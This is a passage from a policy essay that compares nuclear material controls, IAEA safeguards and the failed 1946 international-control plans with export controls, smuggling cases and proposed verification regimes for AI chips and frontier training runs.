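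A shortage of uranium slowed the Soviet programme, whose first reactor depended on captured German stocks. The shortage couldn't have lasted, though, because the Americans and British had bought up only the ore that was easy to obtain, and the rest was still in the ground.

### Fissile material as a chokepoint

Controlling the production of fissile material worked better than controlling uranium ore, because a country cannot build a bomb without fissile material, even if it has a good design and plenty of money. The material is also hard to make. Even a centrifuge plant, the cheaper way to enrich uranium, needs thousands of precise machines, and governments can watch for purchases of the parts.

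Fissile material is also easy to measure. An inspector can weigh it, and its radiation helps identify it. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a known energy, which an instrument can use to estimate how enriched a sample is, and plutonium emits neutrons. Finding hidden material is harder, because highly enriched uranium is only weakly radioactive and a little lead blocks most of its radiation.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts this material in a unit called the significant quantity. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* describes this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded".

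| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 (made from thorium in a reactor) | 8 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg |

The uranium figures count only the uranium-235, so power-station fuel that is 4% uranium-235 reaches one significant quantity at 1,875 kg. A significant quantity allows for material that a bomb-maker would lose during manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, which is the least material that will sustain a chain reaction. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. Some critics argue that the thresholds are too high, because a skilled designer could manage with much less than 8 kg of plutonium.

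The significant quantity is a rough unit, but it lets the IAEA decide how much missing material its inspectors must be able to detect. Detecting that amount can be difficult in a large plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

### The case for controlling chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to govern. The other technical ingredients, data and algorithms, are information that anyone can copy once it is public. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed for this reason.

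Chips are physical objects, and large numbers of them are easy to notice. By the paper's figures, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the building that houses them needs permits and may cover several football fields. Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and two people can't use the same computing capacity at the same time. Officials can also count chips and look up their speed, but they have no good way to measure the talent of a company's researchers.

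Very few companies can make advanced chips. According to AI Frontiers, TSMC in Taiwan dominates production and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Nuclear suppliers are less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, tries to control.

An appendix to the paper compares AI chips with uranium. Miners and enrichment plants turn ore into reactor fuel or bomb material, while chipmakers turn raw materials into chips, which AI developers use to train models that may or may not be dangerous. Both processes are long, expensive and possible to monitor. The appendix proposes borrowing unique identifiers and tamper protection from nuclear accounting so that officials could track advanced chips from the factory to the data centre.

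The appendix also points out that the comparison is inexact, because a chip doesn't become part of the model it trains. A chip is more like a centrifuge, a data centre like an enrichment plant, and data like uranium. Unlike a stolen kilogram of plutonium, which can go into only one bomb, a smuggled chip can help train one model after another.

### How many chips a training run needs

Chip controls rely on a simple relationship between hardware and training, which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues use to estimate how much compute went into a model:

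training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

The speed in this formula is the chip's peak speed. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice, since they lose time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts utilisation at 30% to 50% for large training runs. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020, which took about 2,500 chip-days to train on chips with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. At 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

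Now suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁷ operations, about 120,000 times as many, in 100 days. Its chips each have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of an H100, and it achieves 40% utilisation.

1. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds.
2. Each chip performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million operations, or about 3.5 × 10²¹.
3. Dividing 10²⁷ by this gives about 290,000 chips.

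At 30% utilisation the developer would need about 386,000 chips, and at 50% about 231,000. By the power figures above, 290,000 H100s would draw around 370 megawatts before cooling. A project that large is hard to hide from a government looking for it, though Sastry and colleagues warn that a developer could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. A government also couldn't tell which model the chips are training just by finding the building.

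Running one copy of a finished model takes "perhaps only a few dozen chips", according to the same paper. If a copy needs 30, the 290,000 chips could run nearly 10,000 copies at once. Limiting chips can therefore keep someone from training a frontier model or running it for millions of customers, but it does little to stop a small group that already has the weights and needs only one copy.

### Differences between chips and fissile material

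Very few civilians need separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so governments can treat almost any attempt to buy them as suspicious. Most buyers of AI chips, by contrast, have ordinary commercial reasons for wanting them. An American export rule of November 2026 exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, but servers that recommend videos can often also train a language model.

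Chips also emit no radiation. Sastry and colleagues note that this makes them harder to detect at ports, and that many methods of tracking nuclear material depend on matching its radiation to its known properties. A customs officer who opens a crate of servers has to rely on labels and paperwork.

Unlike uranium-235, chips improve with each generation, so a simple count of them soon becomes misleading. Analysts therefore convert chips to H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's peak speed by that of the H100, a measure that misses improvements in memory and in the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that global computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

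Thresholds for training compute also go out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to use more than 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. If the trend Epoch describes continues, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A regulator that keeps the threshold fixed has to supervise more and more models, but raising it means accepting that, as algorithms improve, models below the threshold will be able to do what only models above it could do before.

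Manufacturers can also design products to fit just under a limit. After the United States first restricted chip exports to China in 2022, Nvidia made slower versions of its chips for that market. Some makers of reactor fuel enrich uranium to 19.75%, just below the 20% limit. But uranium at 19.75% is very poor material for a bomb, whereas a chip just below a speed limit is nearly as useful as one just above it.

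Chip controls have an advantage over controls on nuclear material. Plutonium and uranium-235 last for many thousands of years, so a country that gets enough for a bomb has it more or less permanently. AI chips are outdated within several years, so a developer that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep acquiring new ones.

AI developers can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet, so a government may know where every chip is and still not know who is using it. This problem has no nuclear equivalent, because plutonium for a bomb cannot be used remotely. Copying has no nuclear equivalent either. Sastry and colleagues point out that anyone who obtains a model's published or stolen weights can skip training.

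### American export controls in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences for exports of AI chips to much of the world. The Trump administration announced that spring that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The administration did not formally withdraw the rule until 16 November 2026, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies use.

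Policy on direct sales to China changed several times. In April 2025 the administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it said it would allow sales again. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter ending that month, as Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* recounts. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip from the Hopper generation. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the third quarter of its 2026 financial reporting, then stopped shipping them, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported in November.

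The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* opposed the H200 sales. It calculated that three million of the chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The sales that Nvidia reported in November were much smaller, at $2.4 billion, which would buy about 80,000 chips at around $30,000 each.

The rule of 16 November dealt mainly with chip rental. Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best Nvidia chips had been renting time on them abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Data centres outside the United States that supply "significant volumes of computing power" to firms headquartered in China now have 90 days to get an American licence, or they may lose access to future chips. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to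 Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The Commerce Department's export bureau called this a "logical extension" of the existing licence requirement for sales to Chinese firms, according to ChinaTechNews' *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026).

This could give American officials information they have lacked. ChinaTalk argues that the government can't know how China uses compute unless cloud providers have to identify their customers. But the main penalty is the loss of future American chips, so the rule will work only as long as data centres want to keep buying them.

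American companies that run data centres in the five countries don't need the new licences. Hatz finds a complaint in the research on chip controls that a club of technologically advanced states will widen the gap between itself and everyone else. Exemptions like this add to that complaint, which critics of nuclear nonproliferation also make.

The American government was divided over enforcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, on a trade blacklist, but that the Commerce Department had not done so. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, expected the rule to affect China much more than blacklisting one company would. This is plausible, because a blacklisted company's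 customers can rent from another cloud company.

### Smuggling and prosecutions

In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That is about half of the 290,000 chips in the training example, though the smuggled chips would have gone to many buyers.

*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes smuggling cases that American prosecutors filed between November 2025 and October 2026 against eleven people, two of whom have pleaded guilty. Prosecutors allege that a front company bought the chips legally from an American supplier, the paperwork named a buyer who never took delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia redirected the shipment to China. One alleged front was a real estate company in Tampa, Florida. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged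 Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the court records also mention relabelled goods.

In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). On 8 December the department announced charges in a much larger case (US Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). The indictment adds a scheme involving Megaspeed to earlier allegations about servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026). One of the people charged owns a company that makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according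 to Viviani (*Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*, 2026).

If each chip and its share of the server cost about $40,000, $2.5 billion would pay for around 60,000 chips, or roughly a fifth of the number in the training example. A leak of that size would help a developer considerably but wouldn't by itself close the gap with the largest American companies. Chip controls can work despite some leakage because the effect of a leak depends on the total number of chips. Nuclear controls need to be much tighter, since a single theft of 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium could be enough for a bomb.

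### Location checks

Prosecutors usually act after the chips have been smuggled. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a mechanism that helps verify their location after export.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than about 300 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen can't reply to a server in Singapore in less than about 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. Network delays make chips seem further away than they are, so the servers must be reasonably close to where the chips are supposed to be.

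A smuggler could disconnect the chip or try to extract its key. If the chip stopped responding, officials would at least know which buyer to question, whereas now they may not learn of a diversion for years. But a location check does not address renting, because a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company uses remotely will correctly report that it is in Malaysia.

Buyers may also distrust a chip that reports its location. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Later that year it developed optional software that can help data centre operators check where their chips are.

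### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese developers

The controls have limited the hardware that Chinese developers can get. Huawei, the leading Chinese AI chip company, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch estimates that this is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The formula above gives a sense of what this gap means for training, assuming that each site devotes all its chips to one training run at 40% utilisation.

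| Data centre | H100-equivalents | Days to perform 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 | About 360 |
| Horinger, projected for early 2028 | 141,000 | About 205 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | About 1.2 million | About 25 |

The main limit on Huawei's production is its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026, and that this will fall to 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Huawei would still be far behind in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get from Chinese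 suppliers.

Despite the enormous difference in chip production, the best Chinese open-weight models are only several months behind the American frontier. This is partly because Chinese developers haven't had to rely on Chinese chips. They have bought American ones legally, rented them abroad and obtained them from smugglers. They can also learn from published research and through distillation. The controls, as the United States has enforced them, haven't kept Chinese developers from staying close, though stricter controls might have.

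Chinese companies are also beginning to manage without American chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If it is, Chinese chips are good enough for at least some large training runs. The model's size alone doesn't show how close its training came to a frontier run in compute, which also depends on the amount of data.

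A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, but Huawei sells chips and has an obvious reason to say so. Chinese technology leaders were more cautious in January 2026, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for several years when they can get them. That preference is good evidence that the controls put Chinese developers at a real disadvantage.

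AI Frontiers argues that export controls encourage rivals to develop substitutes, so they can only buy time. The uranium monopoly similarly encouraged prospectors to look for other sources. But uranium-235 from poor ore works as well in a bomb as uranium-235 from Shinkolobwe, while a developer that substitutes slower chips needs more of them, more electricity and more connections between them. It has to pay these extra costs again for each larger model. Chinese developers can probably keep releasing strong models, but they have less compute left for experiments and for serving customers. Those losses would be hard to see in a comparison of each country's best model.

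## International control, inspection and deterrence

Export controls restrict countries that never agreed to them and have good reason to evade them. International agreements can go further, since a country that accepts a limit may also let inspectors check its compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to reach such an agreement on atomic energy in 1946, but led most of the world into a narrower treaty in 1968. People who want international control of AI have borrowed from both attempts, and some have also borrowed from nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that helped keep the two powers from attacking each other.

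### Bohr's appeal and the Acheson-Lilienthal report

Niels Bohr raised the problem of international control before anyone had a bomb. He met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on joint control of atomic energy. He wanted a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security. But, as Zaidi and Dafoe note, he did not explain how anyone would verify an agreement or what would happen to existing plants. Bohr left the meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression. The Soviet Union already had spies at Los Alamos by September, when Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and to investigate Bohr as a possible leak to the Soviets.

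American officials worked out the details of international control after the war. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush proposed control in stages. Countries would share basic science, then gradually open their mines and plants to UN inspectors, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. Stalin agreed in December to a UN commission on atomic energy. The State Department then asked a group of consultants, including Oppenheimer, for a full plan. Their March 1946 report was named after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who chaired the committee in charge.

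The consultants thought inspection alone would fail if countries ran their own plants that could make bomb material. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all such plants and the world's uranium mines. Countries could still run power stations with fuel and a licence from the Authority. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no single country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

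The plan also relied on a technical fix that did not exist. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding an isotope that would spoil it for bombs but leave it usable for power. Other scientists and Groves criticised the idea soon after the report came out, and Zaidi and Dafoe consider it misguided. An AI developer relies on a close parallel to denaturing when it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and then publishes the weights, but other people can cheaply train the refusals away.

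### The Baruch and Gromyko plans

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the American plan to the UN in June 1946. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report and changed it. He left mining and refining to private companies and demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly including atomic attack. Under his plan, the permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto on atomic matters. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything.

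Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a plan that reversed the order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any, so it would have disarmed before a working inspection system existed.

| Plan | Ownership | Inspection | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr, 1944 | Not specified | Exchange of information, no details | Not specified |
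| Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Authority owns mines, refineries and all dangerous plants | Authority licenses and inspects civilian plants | None set out; a country's seizure of a plant would warn the others |
| Baruch, June 1946 | Authority owns or manages dangerous plants; private firms mine and refine | Survey of Soviet resources first, then licensing and inspection | Swift penalties, with no veto |
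| Gromyko, June 1946 | Countries keep their mines and plants | A committee under the Security Council, with the veto | Each country punishes violators under its own laws |

In December ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The United States had exploded two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks.

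### Why the plans failed

The order of the stages determined which country would be exposed if the process broke down halfway. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

Zaidi and Dafoe describe another obstacle, which better drafting could not have removed. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret bomb programme would also have learned a great deal about Soviet defences, and Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in the country at all.

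Neither government wanted an agreement badly enough to take such risks. American officials relied on the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and many expected the monopoly to last for years. In August 1945 Stalin had committed himself to building a Soviet bomb, and Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. By the middle of 1946 both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. Baruch spent much of the time defending the abolition of the veto. The veto hardly mattered, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and a veto can't stop other countries from going to war.

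A RAND report by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), which Hatz summarises, puts more weight on unfairness. On this account, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. It did look like that, but unfairness can't be the whole explanation, because Stalin would almost certainly have rejected the Acheson-Lilienthal report too, and it was fairer than Baruch's version. Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances, such as equal military power or Stalin's death in 1945, could have produced an agreement.

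*You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the plan to a pause in AI development because in both cases the leader offers restraint and a fearful rival refuses it. The two are alike in this way, but the United States wanted to keep its bombs until the plan's last stage. Under a similar offer on AI, the leading country would keep its best models while its rivals opened their data centres to inspection.

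### Mutual vulnerability and the Nonproliferation Treaty

By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, a situation strategists call mutual assured destruction. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and its enemy can destroy 90% of them. The remaining 100 could still destroy the enemy's largest cities, and doubling the arsenal would add little to the threat.

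Deterrence made arms limits tolerable because a country with enough weapons to retaliate could accept a ceiling, and modest cheating by the other side would not change the outcome of a war. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict missile defences, which might have undermined each other's ability to retaliate. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nonproliferation Treaty also became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Many of those countries had American or Soviet promises of protection, which gave them less reason to build their own.

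AI may have no such point at which a government has enough. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau in its strategic value, so governments have less reason to accept a limit if they are behind, or to stop if they are ahead.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its members unequal rights and duties. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them, but promised not to pass them on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection of their nuclear material, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Any member can leave on three months' notice. The treaty required far less of the great powers than the plans of 1946, which would have taken away their bombs and nuclear plants.

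### How Agency safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, carries out the inspections, which it calls safeguards. Each country declares where its nuclear material is and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to detect a diversion before anyone has time to make a weapon. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) puts the Agency's 2022 verification budget at about $150 million. That is less than the cost of the most expensive AI training run.

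Inspectors keep costs down by sampling. Suppose a store has 1,000 containers and its operator has taken a little material from 10% of them. An inspector who carefully measures *n* randomly chosen containers misses the diversion only if all *n* are untouched, which has a probability of about 0.9ⁿ. With 22 containers this is just under 10%, so the chance of detection is about 90%, the lower end of the Agency's standard for the most sensitive material. If the operator has instead emptied a single container, a sample of 22 will probably miss it, so inspectors also take quick, rough measurements of many containers.

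A government can avoid all of this by building an undeclared plant. Under the original agreements, inspectors had very little power to look for one. According to Baker, the usual explanation is that negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants and pass on what they knew.

### What inspectors found and missed

By a count that Baker cites, seven countries have pursued nuclear weapons while members of the treaty, and none acquired one while still a member. Four of these cases show that inspectors were only partly responsible for that outcome.

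| Country | What inspectors detected | How the programme ended |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Missed its secret plants | Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, then much stricter inspections |
| North Korea | Found in 1992 that it had separated more plutonium than it declared | It didn't; the country announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Libya | Missed its secret programme | The government gave it up in 2003 under foreign pressure |
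| Syria | Missed a reactor | Israel bombed it in 2007 |

Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were regularly visiting its declared sites. In response, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors take samples almost anywhere in a country that signs it. Baker knows of no major failure under the protocol but calls it nearly untested, because no country bound by it is known to have tried to build a secret enrichment plant or similar facility. Inspectors still depend on tips from intelligence agencies. For 2021, the International Atomic Energy Agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with the protocol had undeclared material.

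North Korea was a different kind of failure. Inspectors caught the discrepancy, but other governments could not agree on an effective response. The treaty sets no penalties, but the Agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, whose members decide whether and how to respond. Some governments act without waiting for the council. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the Iranian enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, which Agency inspectors had been visiting.

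### How much the treaty achieved

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there would be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were six in 1975, or seven including Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons. There are nine today.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty explains only part of the difference between the twenty nuclear states once forecast and the nine that exist. Forecasts like Kennedy's were based on how many countries could build a bomb, and many of those did not want one. India, Pakistan and Israel did, and they never joined the treaty, so its members were mostly countries that gave up little by promising not to build one. West Germany and Japan had American protection. South Korea stopped its weapons work in the 1970s and Taiwan in 1988, both largely because of American pressure.

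Still, the treaty forced any member that wanted a bomb to work in secret, which is slower, and gave other governments grounds to act when they found out. It also gave a government that had abandoned its weapons programme a way to prove it. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs, joined in 1991 and let inspectors check its account of the programme. The treaty probably kept a few more countries from getting nuclear weapons, but nobody can say how many.

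It contributed much less to the fall in the number of warheads. The world total peaked at around 70,000 in 1986, and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts it at 12,187 in January 2026. Nearly all the reduction came from the United States and Russia, through agreements between them and the end of the Cold War.

### Arms control in 2026

Agreements between nuclear powers need a different kind of verification from the Agency's. In the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites, because the Soviet government thought inspectors would spy. From 1987 they also exchanged lists of missiles and sent inspectors to count them. Baker finds only one allegation of serious secret cheating under the three treaties that used this system. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that one of the treaties banned, and later withdrew from that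 treaty.

New START, the remaining treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 even though the weapons could be counted reliably. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

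President Trump wants a treaty that also includes China. China is reluctant, partly because its arsenal is smaller, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). In November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A general statement like this is much easier to agree on than a numerical limit on warheads. The number of usable warheads worldwide grew by about 130 during 2025, even though the total, which includes retired warheads, is still falling.

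### When restraint pays

Countries that lead in AI face the same choice that arose in 1946, whether to hold back without knowing if a rival will. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this choice with invented payoffs for a country that either races to build AGI or holds back.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 5 | 0 |
| Country races | 3 | 1 |

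If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 5*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Holding back is the better choice whenever *p* is above one third, and inspection helps because it can raise *p*.

This result depends on valuing racing at 3 when the rival holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum keep that value low because they think a race increases the risk of catastrophe even for the winner, and because the winner might not gain a lasting advantage. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world might put it at 6. Racing is then worth 1 + 5*p* and restraint only 5*p*, so racing is the better choice however much a government trusts its rival. An agreement between governments that think this way would need penalties for racing as well as inspections.

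### An Atomic Energy Agency for AI

The Agency is the most popular model for an international AI body. Like Altman and Guterres, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has held it up as an example, according to AI Frontiers. Inspectors from such a body could count chips, visit data centres, ask for records of training runs above a compute threshold, and test finished models for dangerous abilities.

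Inspectors would miss dangerous models trained below the threshold and copies of weights moved elsewhere. Their tests would also provide weaker evidence than nuclear measurements do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect harm from AI in advance. A model that fails to explain how to make a virus during a test might still do so if the inspector asked differently.

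Whether a nuclear-style body suits AI depends on the kind of AI. Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) lists three conditions for such a body: a serious risk of broad harm, a need for substantial resources, and physical assets that can be monitored. The last two conditions hold for training a frontier model but not for running an open-weight model on a few dozen chips.

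Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter written with James McKeon, complains that AI researchers conflate the Agency's work with arms control. The Agency checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, and has never been responsible for limiting the American or Soviet arsenals. The United States and China, which have the leading AI models, are in the position of the countries that were allowed to keep their bombs. An Agency for AI could help stop other countries from catching up, but restraining the leaders would take something closer to an arms control treaty such as New START.

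An AI agency might also be slow to gain useful powers. The IAEA had existed for forty years before the Additional Protocol, which governments accepted only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb undetected. AI Frontiers warns that the nuclear model inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular industries. That is a good reason not to wait for an agency, but a government could write rules for hospitals and banks while negotiating over frontier models.

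### A nonproliferation treaty for AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) propose NPT+, which combines nonproliferation with agreed norms on how countries that have a technology may use it. They think no other multilateral approach to powerful military technology has a strong precedent. According to Hatz, they also revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control, while admitting how much sovereignty countries would have to give up. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", another 2024 proposal that Hatz reviews, comes closer to the original bargain. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly keep chips and other essential inputs from countries that stayed out.

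Under either scheme, inspectors would count chips and look for large training runs in places that had promised not to host them. Compliance with norms of use would be much harder to check. Sensors around the world can pick up a nuclear test, but a government that uses an AI model to plan a cyberattack runs it on the same servers it uses for other work.

Nonproliferation also requires the countries with the technology to stop giving it away. The nuclear powers had strong reasons to stop. Chinese companies publish the weights of models only months behind the American frontier, which wins them users abroad, so negotiators of a treaty in 2026 would first have to persuade China to end the practice. Countries without frontier models would want something in return, and many would remember that the nuclear powers promised to disarm and still have their weapons.

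### Verification through chips

Baker's proposal is narrower and more practical. It covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips, which governments can count. Inspectors would keep accounts of these chips, much as the Agency does with uranium, and check that nobody had tampered with a verification mechanism built into each one.

Baker draws on work by Yonadav Shavit to explain how this mechanism might work. A chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the weights it was training. Inspectors would later get a record of the training run from the developer and repeat small parts of the run to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. They could then check how much compute the run had used, or whether the developer had followed agreed rules, without taking a copy of the model.

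The arithmetic of the uranium store also applies to chips. If a country has a million declared chips and a company secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, 1% of the chips hold evidence of it. A random sample of about 230 chips has a 90% chance of including at least one of those. But sampling works only on chips that inspectors know about. They could miss a data centre full of smuggled chips, just as they missed Iraq's secret plants, and they would have trouble with older chips that lacked the mechanism.

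Baker looks for a nuclear precedent for each objection that governments would probably raise. Companies will not want to reveal where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost no more than countries already accept for nuclear plants. If governments object that nobody has done this before, they can start with a weak system and strengthen it, which is how every strong nuclear system began.

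This argument is persuasive about cost and precedent but less so about secrecy. An inspector who learns the location of a missile base gains information valuable to an enemy but doesn't gain a missile, whereas an inspector with access to a model's weights could copy the model. Baker accepts that the scheme requires inspection methods that protect such secrets, and that these methods need more research.

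Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political and expect the same for AI. They advise researchers to do the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and propose exchanges between verification experts. One precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later, both countries ratified treaties that limited the size of nuclear tests.

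### Agreements on AI so far

No agreement in force lets international inspectors examine a frontier model or count a country's AI chips. The two leading countries, the United States and China, have also moved in different directions. In February 2025 US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, recounts that the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI that July. The proposal would give China a large part in writing any rules, which may be one reason the United States has been cool towards it.

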